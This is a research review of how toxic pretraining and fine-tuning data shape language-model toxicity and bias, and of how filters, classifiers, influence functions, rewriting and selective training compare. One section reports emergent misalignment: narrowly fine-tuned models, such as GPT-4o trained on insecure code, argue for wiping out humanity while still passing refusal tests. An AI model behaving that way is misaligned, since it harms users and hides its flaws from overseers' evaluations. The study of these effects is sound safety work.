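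The results with weak steering support their case best, because toxicity fell much further in the 4chan model than in the clean model and perplexity barely rose. With stronger steering, the 4chan model loses part of this advantage. The clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering have similar perplexity, and on RealToxicityPrompts the clean model is slightly less toxic (13.3 against 14.3). The 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen, but the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which probably makes steering look more effective on prompts from that dataset.

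The perplexity results are also a problem for the entanglement explanation. Strong steering raised perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3 in the 4chan model, but only from 13.5 to 17.8 in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage there. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same steering setting may push activations further in one model than in another. But the researchers never measured entanglement in the Olmo models. Their probes measured how well activations separate toxic from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others.

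For developers, the results with ordinary post-training matter more than those with steering. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the clean model scored 29.7 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0, with nearly the same perplexity. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers gave a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8. The DPO result is the study's strongest evidence that the benefit of the 4chan data isn't specific to steering.

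The researchers also attacked the models with prompts optimised to extract harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time for both models.

### How far the 4chan result carries

These models were small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and their MMLU scores were only slightly above chance. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens might learn a good representation of toxicity from filtered data alone, since even C4 still contains many hateful pages. In that case, adding 4chan data would make the model more likely to produce abuse, with little benefit. No larger-scale replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so this remains a guess.

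The choice of corpora is a bigger limitation. 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity, because it consists of short, informal replies between anonymous people. The researchers didn't train a model on C4 plus an equal amount of civil forum conversation, so they can't tell whether the abuse itself helped or whether any large collection of informal conversation would have done the same.

A model that learns to recognize toxic text can also learn to associate it with particular groups of people. In another check, the researchers trained probes on a different set of labelled comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, which they took as a sign that the 4chan model understood toxicity better. But the clean model's list also includes "Gay", and the 4chan model's includes "Jew"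 and "Jews". These are ordinary names for groups of people, so steering a model away from its toxicity direction might also make it avoid mentioning those groups, though the study didn't test for that.

The researchers show that training on less toxic data doesn't always lead to less toxic output once post-training is included. They tested only one model size and one toxic corpus, which is too little to support their claim of a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. They advise developers to find the right amount of toxic data by experiment, and warn that 25% is far too much.

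### Filtering and harmful requests

Maini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about filtering, using a different measure. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of a corpus, taught each one to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

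| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made compliance worse, while the added material made it better. The team's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that the filtered model lost too much ordinary text about difficult subjects. Keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of harmless material, such as history and news on sensitive subjects, and the team's classifier is prone to false alarms.

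Before the mathematics training, all the models had refused nearly every harmful request, so testing only then would have missed the differences between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pretraining data affects how long refusals last. It provides little evidence about hate speech, because it didn't measure how often the models wrote any.

### Why filtering may work for knowledge but not for toxicity

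Filtering has had much more durable effects on specialised knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed biology text that could help someone develop a weapon and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, and filtering didn't reduce their other abilities.

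O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models that Maini's team had released. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and prompts containing a few examples of bad answers also worked against them. To explain the contrast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

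The suggestion makes sense because a model can't work out a laboratory technique from unrelated text, but it can put together an insult from ordinary words. Several experiments have found that filtering lowers the toxicity of base models, though a few toxic examples or an abusive prompt may be enough to undo the effect.

If the distinction is correct, filtering could permanently weaken a model's ability to recognise coded slurs and obscure antisemitic memes, because understanding them takes precise knowledge from a small number of pages. The same filtering could reduce the model's tendency to be abusive only temporarily. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and they didn't train toxicity-filtered models. The contrast comes from separate studies with different model sizes, data and attacks.

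### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general.

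Betley and colleagues found that models trained to ignore their safety rules comply with harmful requests but don't otherwise behave badly. Models trained on insecure code, by contrast, usually still refuse explicit harmful requests but misbehave on unrelated questions, so testing only whether they comply with harmful requests could miss much of the problem.

The effect varies widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 sentences. They ran the experiment twice. Only two models became significantly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs with an effect, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

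*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link with model size in eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The studies don't necessarily conflict, since none of these models had more than 200 billion parameters. The study also used 13 datasets, including wrong financial advice and wrong mathematics, and these may affect small models more than insecure code does.

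Their study is the most useful one here because it scores abusive content and discrimination separately. None of the 13 datasets targeted either behaviour, so any increase is a side effect. They express it as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's abusive answers rise from 10% to 28%, the shift is that 18-point rise divided by the largest possible rise, 90 points, which gives 0.20. Averaged over the datasets, five of the eight models had shifts between 0.16 and 0.33 for both abusive content and discrimination. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the largest shifts, 0.64 for abusive content and 0.70 for discrimination, but it also lost almost seven points on ability tests, so part of its shift may come from general damage to the model. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, hardly changed, possibly because the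 fine-tuning method fully altered only some of its layers.

Text can cause these effects even if it contains nothing offensive for a toxicity filter to catch. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were false according to the models' own probabilities. Training on wrong answers to mathematics questions raised the share of misaligned answers from 4% to over 60%.

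### Why the effect spreads

Researchers disagree about why training a model to behave badly on one subject makes it behave badly on others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) attribute this to a persona, a pattern of behaviour learned in pretraining that fine-tuning strengthens. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, 2026) found that different harmful datasets produce the same internal direction for misalignment. They argue that behaving badly everywhere is a simpler and more stable solution for a model than behaving badly on one subject.

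Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both accounts in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that models tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data in the models' internal representations. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general direction that carried over between models.

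On this view, fine-tuning on hateful posts should mainly affect conversations that resemble them, such as arguments about immigration. If a persona is responsible, the damage could also extend to unrelated subjects, such as cooking. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't rule out some effect on them.

Two findings may reassure developers who include a little abusive text by accident. Wang and colleagues found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Changes to pretraining may help less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how pretraining text discusses AI, which lowered misalignment at first, but all four of its models still became misaligned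 after harmful fine-tuning.

### Swearing, Reddit threads and junk posts

Most of these experiments used machine-written bad advice or code. Far fewer controlled tests have used offensive text written by people, although hobbyists have fine-tuned models on posts from hateful forums, as with GPT-4chan in 2022.

The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* tested the effect of swearing alone. Its author had a model write factual articles on Wikipedia topics, rewrote them with frequent swear words, and removed any that insulted the reader or an ethnic group. The roughly 2,000 articles left were offensive but not toxic or hateful, as this report uses those terms. Training on them made Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, generally crude in conversation.

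A model judging the answers rated many as badly misaligned, even though it was told to ignore swearing. The author read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and found that only a minority were clearly malicious. Most sounded like someone who swears a lot. The crude persona had spread, but the high misalignment score was largely due to the judge. Because the study relied on one small model and one main reader, it is weak evidence about how often swearing leads to harmful answers, though better evidence that automatic judges exaggerate the problem.

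In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) produced some misalignment on the first attempt by training a model on only 200 scatological answers. The answers were harmless but broke ordinary rules of conversation. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model can generalise from bad manners as well as from bad advice, although the results may be milder.

A more direct test of toxicity is to fine-tune a model on Reddit text and measure what it writes. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) had models reply to 128 toxic messages. Without fine-tuning, no reply exceeded the toxicity threshold. Fine-tuning on Reddit data multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. The model had probably learned the tone from the Reddit data rather than from the earlier comments of the person it was answering, because toxicity was higher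 when it wasn't given those comments (9.9%) than when it was (7.6%). This experiment comes closest to what a developer would see after fine-tuning on ordinary forum text.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested low-quality text from Twitter, now called X. They used two definitions of junk. By the first, junk posts were short and very popular, while the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. By the second, a language model picked out posts with superficial subjects or attention-seeking wording. The researchers trained four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these posts, then repeated some instruction training. For Llama 3 8B, the results included:

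| Measure | Original model | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | Higher-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, AdvBench | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Unsafe answers, hh-rlhf | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| "Psychopathy" in a questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| School science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |

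Junk posts usually did more damage than the comparison posts, but the comparison posts also changed the model a great deal. The model's "psychopathy" score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with junk posts, and it rose more than half as much with long, unpopular comparison posts. Some of the rise with the comparison posts may come from the repeated instruction training, which the original model didn't have. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, low-quality and higher-quality posts gave almost the same result.

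Junk also differs from toxicity. A boastful post about getting rich is junk by the second definition, while a long, unpopular racist essay could count as good text by the first. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning, compliance and questionnaire answers, not how often the models were abusive. Their experiment is a reason to be careful with social-media text in general, but it doesn't show that the abuse in it caused the decline.

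### Bias without toxic text

Models can also acquire biased associations from text that no toxicity classifier would flag. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery studied this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) by pretraining small BERT-like models on about 100 million words from sources such as children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Each training run takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could change the corpus and retrain several times.

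Words for men made up 2.07% of this corpus and words for women 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the gender switched, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. Training on the enlarged corpus clearly reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from balancing the genders.

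Toxic text also contributed to stereotype bias. A classifier flagged 3.12% of the sentences as toxic, and removing toxic sentences reduced the bias more than removing the same number of non-toxic ones. This comparison matters because better language models tend to show more bias on these tests, so damaging a model in any way can make it look fairer. Among nine small models of this type, ability and bias had a correlation of 0.83.

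These experiments provide limited evidence that filtering toxic text reduces bias. The models were tiny, they predict hidden words instead of writing answers, and CrowS-Pairs has the faults described earlier. Filtering also doesn't correct the imbalance between men and women in the remaining text.

Fine-tuning can make models more biased even when the training data contains no toxic text. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models only on examples that were appropriate in their own context. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because the models applied behaviour learned in one context to another where it was wrong. Checking the training examples one by one would not have revealed the problem.

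Tests for general misbehaviour can miss this kind of change. Domingues and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to these, but their discrimination shift was 0.18. Across all the models and datasets, scores on the eight questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content. When two models had the same score but behaved differently, the largest difference was most often in deception, and next most often in discrimination. However, the discrimination test compares each answer with a reference answer, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions can also appear more biased.

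## Filtering, rewriting and labelling toxic text before training

Developers can reduce the abuse a model learns from its training corpus by deleting toxic text, rewriting it, or keeping it and changing what the model learns from it. Deletion is the usual choice. Every method relies on a program to find the toxic text, and that program's mistakes cause most of the side effects.

### Why most of the deleted text can be harmless

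Toxic documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can delete more harmless documents than toxic ones. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Of a million documents, 1% are toxic. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Toxic documents removed: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Harmless documents removed: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800
- Total removed: 28,800, of which 31% are toxic

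In general, if π is the share of documents that are toxic, r the share of those that the filter catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

toxic share of the removed text = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

To make 90% of the removed documents toxic, the filter in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%.

The filter is still useful. It reduces the toxic share from 1% to 0.1%, leaving 1,000 toxic documents among 971,200, and removes 2% of the harmless text. A developer with more web pages than the training run needs can easily do without that text.

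False alarms are harder to accept if they fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose that 1,000 of the harmless documents are in a minority dialect and the filter wrongly flags 400 of them. The dialect loses 40% of its harmless documents, but the overall error rate barely changes because those 400 are only 2% of all the false alarms.

### Word and address blocklists

The simplest filter deletes every document that contains any word on a list, regardless of how the word is used. C4's filter used a public list originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

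Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured what the word list removed by comparing C4 with a version made without it. The list deleted 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), which contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept, because a long document has more chances to include a listed word.

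Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. The 16 groups that were largely sexual held 31% of the documents, so most of the deleted text was not pornography. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. In a sample they read, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

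Dodge and colleagues also used a program that estimates a document's dialect from its words. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. The program was trained on tweets, so it may misclassify web pages, and swear words that are common in tweets could make a page more likely both to be labelled as a minority dialect and to be removed by the blocklist. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Dodge and colleagues advise against any use of blocklists to filter web text.

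The choice of list also determines which kind of harm the filter targets. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran two lists over the same web pages. C4's list most often matched sexual words. The other list, drawn from a hate speech database, mostly matched terms for race and sexuality, but its five most frequent matches also included the phrase "married to".

An address blocklist removes whole websites. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes all text from addresses on a semi-automatically compiled blocklist. This method suits sites devoted to pornography or hate but works badly on mixed sites such as newspapers, where the developer has to either lose the articles or keep the worst reader comments. The list also goes out of date as sites move.

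### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier can take the surrounding words into account. It scores each document or sentence, and the developer deletes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. The threshold matters a great deal, as Welbl and colleagues found when they filtered C4 with Perspective:

| Remove documents that score above | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 22% |

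Perspective gave only 0.6% of C4's documents a score of 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off for calling a text toxic. The mildest of these filters therefore deleted about 25 times as many documents as Perspective rated probably toxic, and the strictest deleted about 130 times as many.

The strictest filter made the model much worse at predicting text. With 1.4 billion parameters, the model did about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction error rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones.

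A moderate filter need not harm a model this much. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) removed documents that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.25 and replaced them with clean text from the same source. A billion-parameter model's perplexity, measured only on non-toxic text, hardly changed (18.7 without the filter, 18.6 with it), and its LAMBADA accuracy fell by less than two points. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.59 to 0.38, compared with 0.46 when a word list was used as the filter. Detoxify was also used to measure toxicity, so this comparison favours the classifier, as Coalson and colleagues intended.

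Toxicity classifiers differ in which text they flag for deletion. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three over the same sentences. Perspective flagged 459, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier used for the open corpus Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Because the results vary this much, readers learn very little from the phrase "filtered for toxicity" unless the developer also names the classifier and threshold.

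Developers also have to decide how much text to remove around a toxic sentence. Removing the whole document discards usable text, but removing only the sentence can make what remains misleading. If a filter deletes an insult from a conversation but keeps the angry reply, the reply looks unprovoked, and a model trained on it may form a mistaken picture of when people get angry.

### Quality filters

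A quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish good reference text, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. The developer keeps the pages that resemble the reference text. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3. The filter is meant to remove spam and gibberish, but a developer might hope that it also removes abuse.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether quality filters also remove sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers flag. They used two filters, each trained on 50,000 reference documents and 50,000 random ones. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of the flagged ones. The filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones.

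In both cases, the filter kept flagged sentences more often than sentences in general, which made the remaining text slightly more toxic. With OpenWebText as the reference, the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. OpenWebText had the highest rate of flagged documents of any web corpus in the comparison by Elazar and colleagues, so a filter that selects for similarity to it would not be expected to remove toxic text. However, the test covered only sentences that name a well-known person, and many of the flags are false alarms.

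### Whose text the filters remove

The same experiment measured which people disappear from a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from Common Crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. Each filter removed the following shares of mentions:

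| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
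| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women than of men. The gap was large for profanity-check and Dolma's classifier but almost zero for Perspective, and the hate-speech list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The quality filters removed far more text, and they removed more mentions of men than of women.

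Pornography is one reason the filters removed pages about women. "Pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation for Western women, although it was not among their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The filters therefore worked partly as intended, but removing these pages still leaves less text about women in the corpus.

Filtering has a small effect on the overall balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, from the figures in the table, about 21.2% after C4's word list. The OpenWebText filter raised their share to about 24.7%. Most of the imbalance comes from the web pages, and no filter tested came close to correcting it.

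Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering affected trained models. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for sentences about women. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, but filtering worsened its predictions most for this group. The unfiltered model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

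Average prediction error can also hide damage. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that reject some of a model's output. If such a filter accepts at least a share ε of texts that are n tokens long, the error per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

For texts of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts only one in ten, the limit is 0.023, so the filter could reject every text about female actors and the average would barely change. Welbl and colleagues warn that measurements of training filters have a similar weakness, so a small gap in prediction error doesn't prove that a filter treated groups equally.

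Methods that make an already trained model less toxic have the same bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them on GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering the model's output with a classifier. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times under strong detoxification with another steering method.

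The second steering method's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison. They trace the bias to the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. Minority dialects and identity terms appear too often in these comments with the label "toxic", partly because raters misjudge the dialects and partly because so much abuse targets these groups. A pretraining filter that learns from the same kind of labels will make the same mistakes.

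### Conditional-likelihood filtering

Labels are not the only way to tell a program what to remove. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model's own sense of what is likely to come next:

1. Train a model on unfiltered text.
2. Write a few "trigger phrases", short statements of the views to remove. One of theirs asserts that one race is inferior to another.
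3. Take the opening of each document, add a trigger phrase to the end, and compute log P(phrase | document).
4. Delete the documents that make any of the phrases too probable.

A language model gives a racist sentence a much higher probability after a white supremacist essay than after a recipe. The method can therefore find hateful documents that contain no listed words, and a developer can target a new kind of rhetoric by writing another phrase. The developer must first train a model on unfiltered text, because the method needs a model that has learned to recognise such rhetoric. Ngo and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters after models with 128 million and 355 million failed to find relevant text reliably.

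Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read samples of the results:

| | Harmful | Discusses or opposes harmful views | Harmless | Unreadable or not English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed for removal | 9.4% | 5.9% | 83.2% | 1.6% |
| Proposed to keep | 0.7% | 0.8% | 92.7% | 5.9% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common in the text proposed for removal as in the rest, so the scores help identify them, but five in six of the proposed deletions were harmless. The final threshold removed 3.7% of the corpus. If the shares in the table held at that threshold, the filter caught only about a third of the harmful documents.

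Ngo and colleagues' method typically errs by removing documents that share a trigger phrase's subject but not its opinion. Any text about politics makes a political statement more probable, whichever side it takes. One trigger phrase was an attack on anti-fascist activists, and the pages removed with it included a newspaper's rules asking readers to keep their comments civil. The method also scores only the opening of each document, at most 384 tokens including the phrase, so it misses abuse further down. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus contained so much news. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a censor could use the same procedure to remove the opposition's views.

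Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on the results. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 with unfiltered text, 0.88 with a word blocklist, and 0.78 with both the blocklist and their new method. The blocklist alone lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 68% to 62%, but the model with both filters scored 67.5%. They take this as a sign that their method produces a better corpus. The result is odd because the blocklist had already removed everything it matched from that corpus too. It could be partly chance, since there is only one figure for each model.

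### Offensive sentences in a standard benchmark

Filtered models still did worse than unfiltered ones on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a long-established test of how well models predict news text. To see whether the test's content explained the gap, Ngo and colleagues searched it for words on their blocklist and found them in 2.3% of the test examples.

Many of these examples are harmless, such as a report about a delivery driver whose rear-view camera picked up pornography. Others are plainly abusive, including one that calls a party's voters morons and its politicians traitors, and one whose writer hopes the defendants in a court case will be raped. The benchmark is meant to measure general language modelling, so this is the clearest case of test data containing offensive text that was not deliberately sought. Lower perplexity counts as better, so a model's score improves when it predicts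 these sentences well, as it does with any others.

That could give developers a reason to keep toxic text in their training data. To find out, Ngo and colleagues trained two small models and measured their perplexity with and without the examples that contain listed words:

| Training text | Full test | Test without listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Filtered with the blocklist | 80.4 | 94.3 |

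The filtered model's perplexity is 10% higher in both columns, so the offensive examples don't explain why it did worse, although Ngo and colleagues describe them as a partial explanation. The two versions of the test probably differed in some other way too, because both models' perplexity rose by 17% when the examples were removed, far more than dropping 2.3% of a test should be able to cause.

The finding is still a good reason to audit a benchmark before publishing it. Paloma's designers knew which of their sources were hateful and could leave them out of the main comparison. Users of the One Billion Word Benchmark couldn't exclude its offensive examples because nobody had labelled them.

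### Tracing toxic output back to the training text

The filters so far judge a text by what it looks like. Influence functions try to estimate what it does to the model. Leaving out some details, the influence of a training text x on a toxic continuation c is

−∇log P(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where L(x) is the model's prediction error on x. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise a quantity fastest, and H describes how sharply the total error curves. If the result is large and positive, training more on x would make the toxic continuation more probable.

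Coalson and colleagues tried deleting the most influential documents from a small model's training data, but it hardly worked. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by a third and raised perplexity by 21%. The influential documents were full of ordinary words, and a few toxic words in a long document were easy to miss.

Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores single tokens. It also subtracts each token's influence on harmless continuations, so that words such as "the" drop out. It selects up to 2% of all tokens, favouring documents with many high scores, and includes the immediate neighbours of each selected token. The text stays in the corpus, but training now minimises

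−Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + Σ log P(selected tokens),

which rewards the model for making the selected tokens improbable. For a model with a billion parameters, the results were:

| Treatment | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.458 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

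IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it also clearly reduced fluency. The loss of fluency nearly disappeared when Coalson and colleagues applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining. The test prompts and the toxic examples that guided the selection both came from RealToxicityPrompts, although the two sets didn't overlap. Implicit toxicity, measured with a separate classifier, also fell from 0.55 to 0.25, so the gain isn't specific to Detoxify.

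Coalson and colleagues wanted a model that never learned to be toxic, and it is less clear that they achieved this. They report that toxic words stay improbable in all of the model's internal layers. But when they pushed its activations along its toxicity direction, toward more toxic text, expected maximum toxicity rose to 1.0, the highest possible score. The model seems to have learned to suppress toxic text rather than never having learned to produce it.

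Using a much smaller model and some shortcuts makes computing power less of an obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens on one high-end chip took 145 hours with a billion-parameter model, but these changes reduced the time to 7.5 hours with similar results. A trillion tokens would take about 7,500 hours at that rate, though nobody seems to have tried the method at that scale. The largest model in these experiments had 2.8 billion parameters.

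### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting removes the abuse from a toxic document but keeps the information, as Maini and colleagues did for part of their safety corpus. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) defines the general task as using a language model to make each text meet some standard, such as not being toxic, while changing it as little as possible.

They tested this on 4chan by taking a message and a reply to it from each of 100,000 discussions and asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite both. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that the same model invented from scratch. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while the invented conversations resembled one another.

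Jiang and colleagues tested whether the rewritten messages kept useful information by having the model turn facts from the original messages into questions. After training on the rewritten messages, a smaller model answered 92% of a sample correctly, more than it could before. Its style also became more human. Gemini almost always recognised its replies as machine-written before the training, but failed to recognise 31% of its replies afterwards.

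The main drawback of rewriting is the computation it requires. In the worst case, rewriting a corpus takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it. However, the developer has to rewrite the corpus only once, because later models can be trained on the same version. Smaller models may also be able to do the rewriting.

*Detoxification for LLM* adds further controls to the rewriting. Its authors first trained a small model on hate speech. While a larger model rewrites a text, the method lowers the probability of words that the hateful model likes much more than the larger one does. It then produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

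0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original.

The researchers rewrote a hate speech dataset this way and fine-tuned existing models on the result. The share of test prompts that led GPT-2 XL to write something toxic fell from 54% to 18%. The abstract's figure of 42% to 18% compares the method with the best earlier ones. Fine-tuning on text rewritten with a plain instruction reduced the share only to 48%, so the extra controls accounted for most of the reduction.

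They also damaged the models' writing. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of word pairs in its output fell by half. Llama 2's general knowledge score fell by two points and Falcon's by four. The researchers present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it only by fine-tuning models that were already trained, so its effect on a model pretrained on rewritten text is unknown.

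Rewriting has a more basic problem with hate speech. Making a rude restaurant review polite fixes it, but a racist tirade made polite with its meaning intact is still hate speech, and is harder for toxicity scorers to detect. A method that rewards similarity to a hateful original encourages this result. Neither study's toxicity scores can rule it out. A better check would be for people to read a sample of the rewrites and judge whether the hostile claim is still there.

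### Tags and selective training

A less expensive way to keep toxic text is to label it. The developer puts a tag before each passage according to its toxicity score, trains on everything, and adds the "harmless" tag whenever the finished model writes. The model should learn to associate abuse with the other tag. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that the model still learns to write toxic text, and that anyone who can download the model can change the tag.

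Their alternative, called SLUNG, lets the model read toxic text without rewarding it for predicting that text. A classifier marks the toxic sentences, and the training penalty then depends on the kind of token. If p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, the penalty is:

- −log p for an ordinary token, as in normal training
- 0 for a toxic token, in the "masked" version
- −log(1 − p) for a toxic token, in the "unlikelihood" version

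Suppose one user in a thread insults another and a moderator bans the offender. The model is not trained to predict the insult, but the insult stays in its context while it learns to predict the ban. Recognising the insult can improve that prediction.

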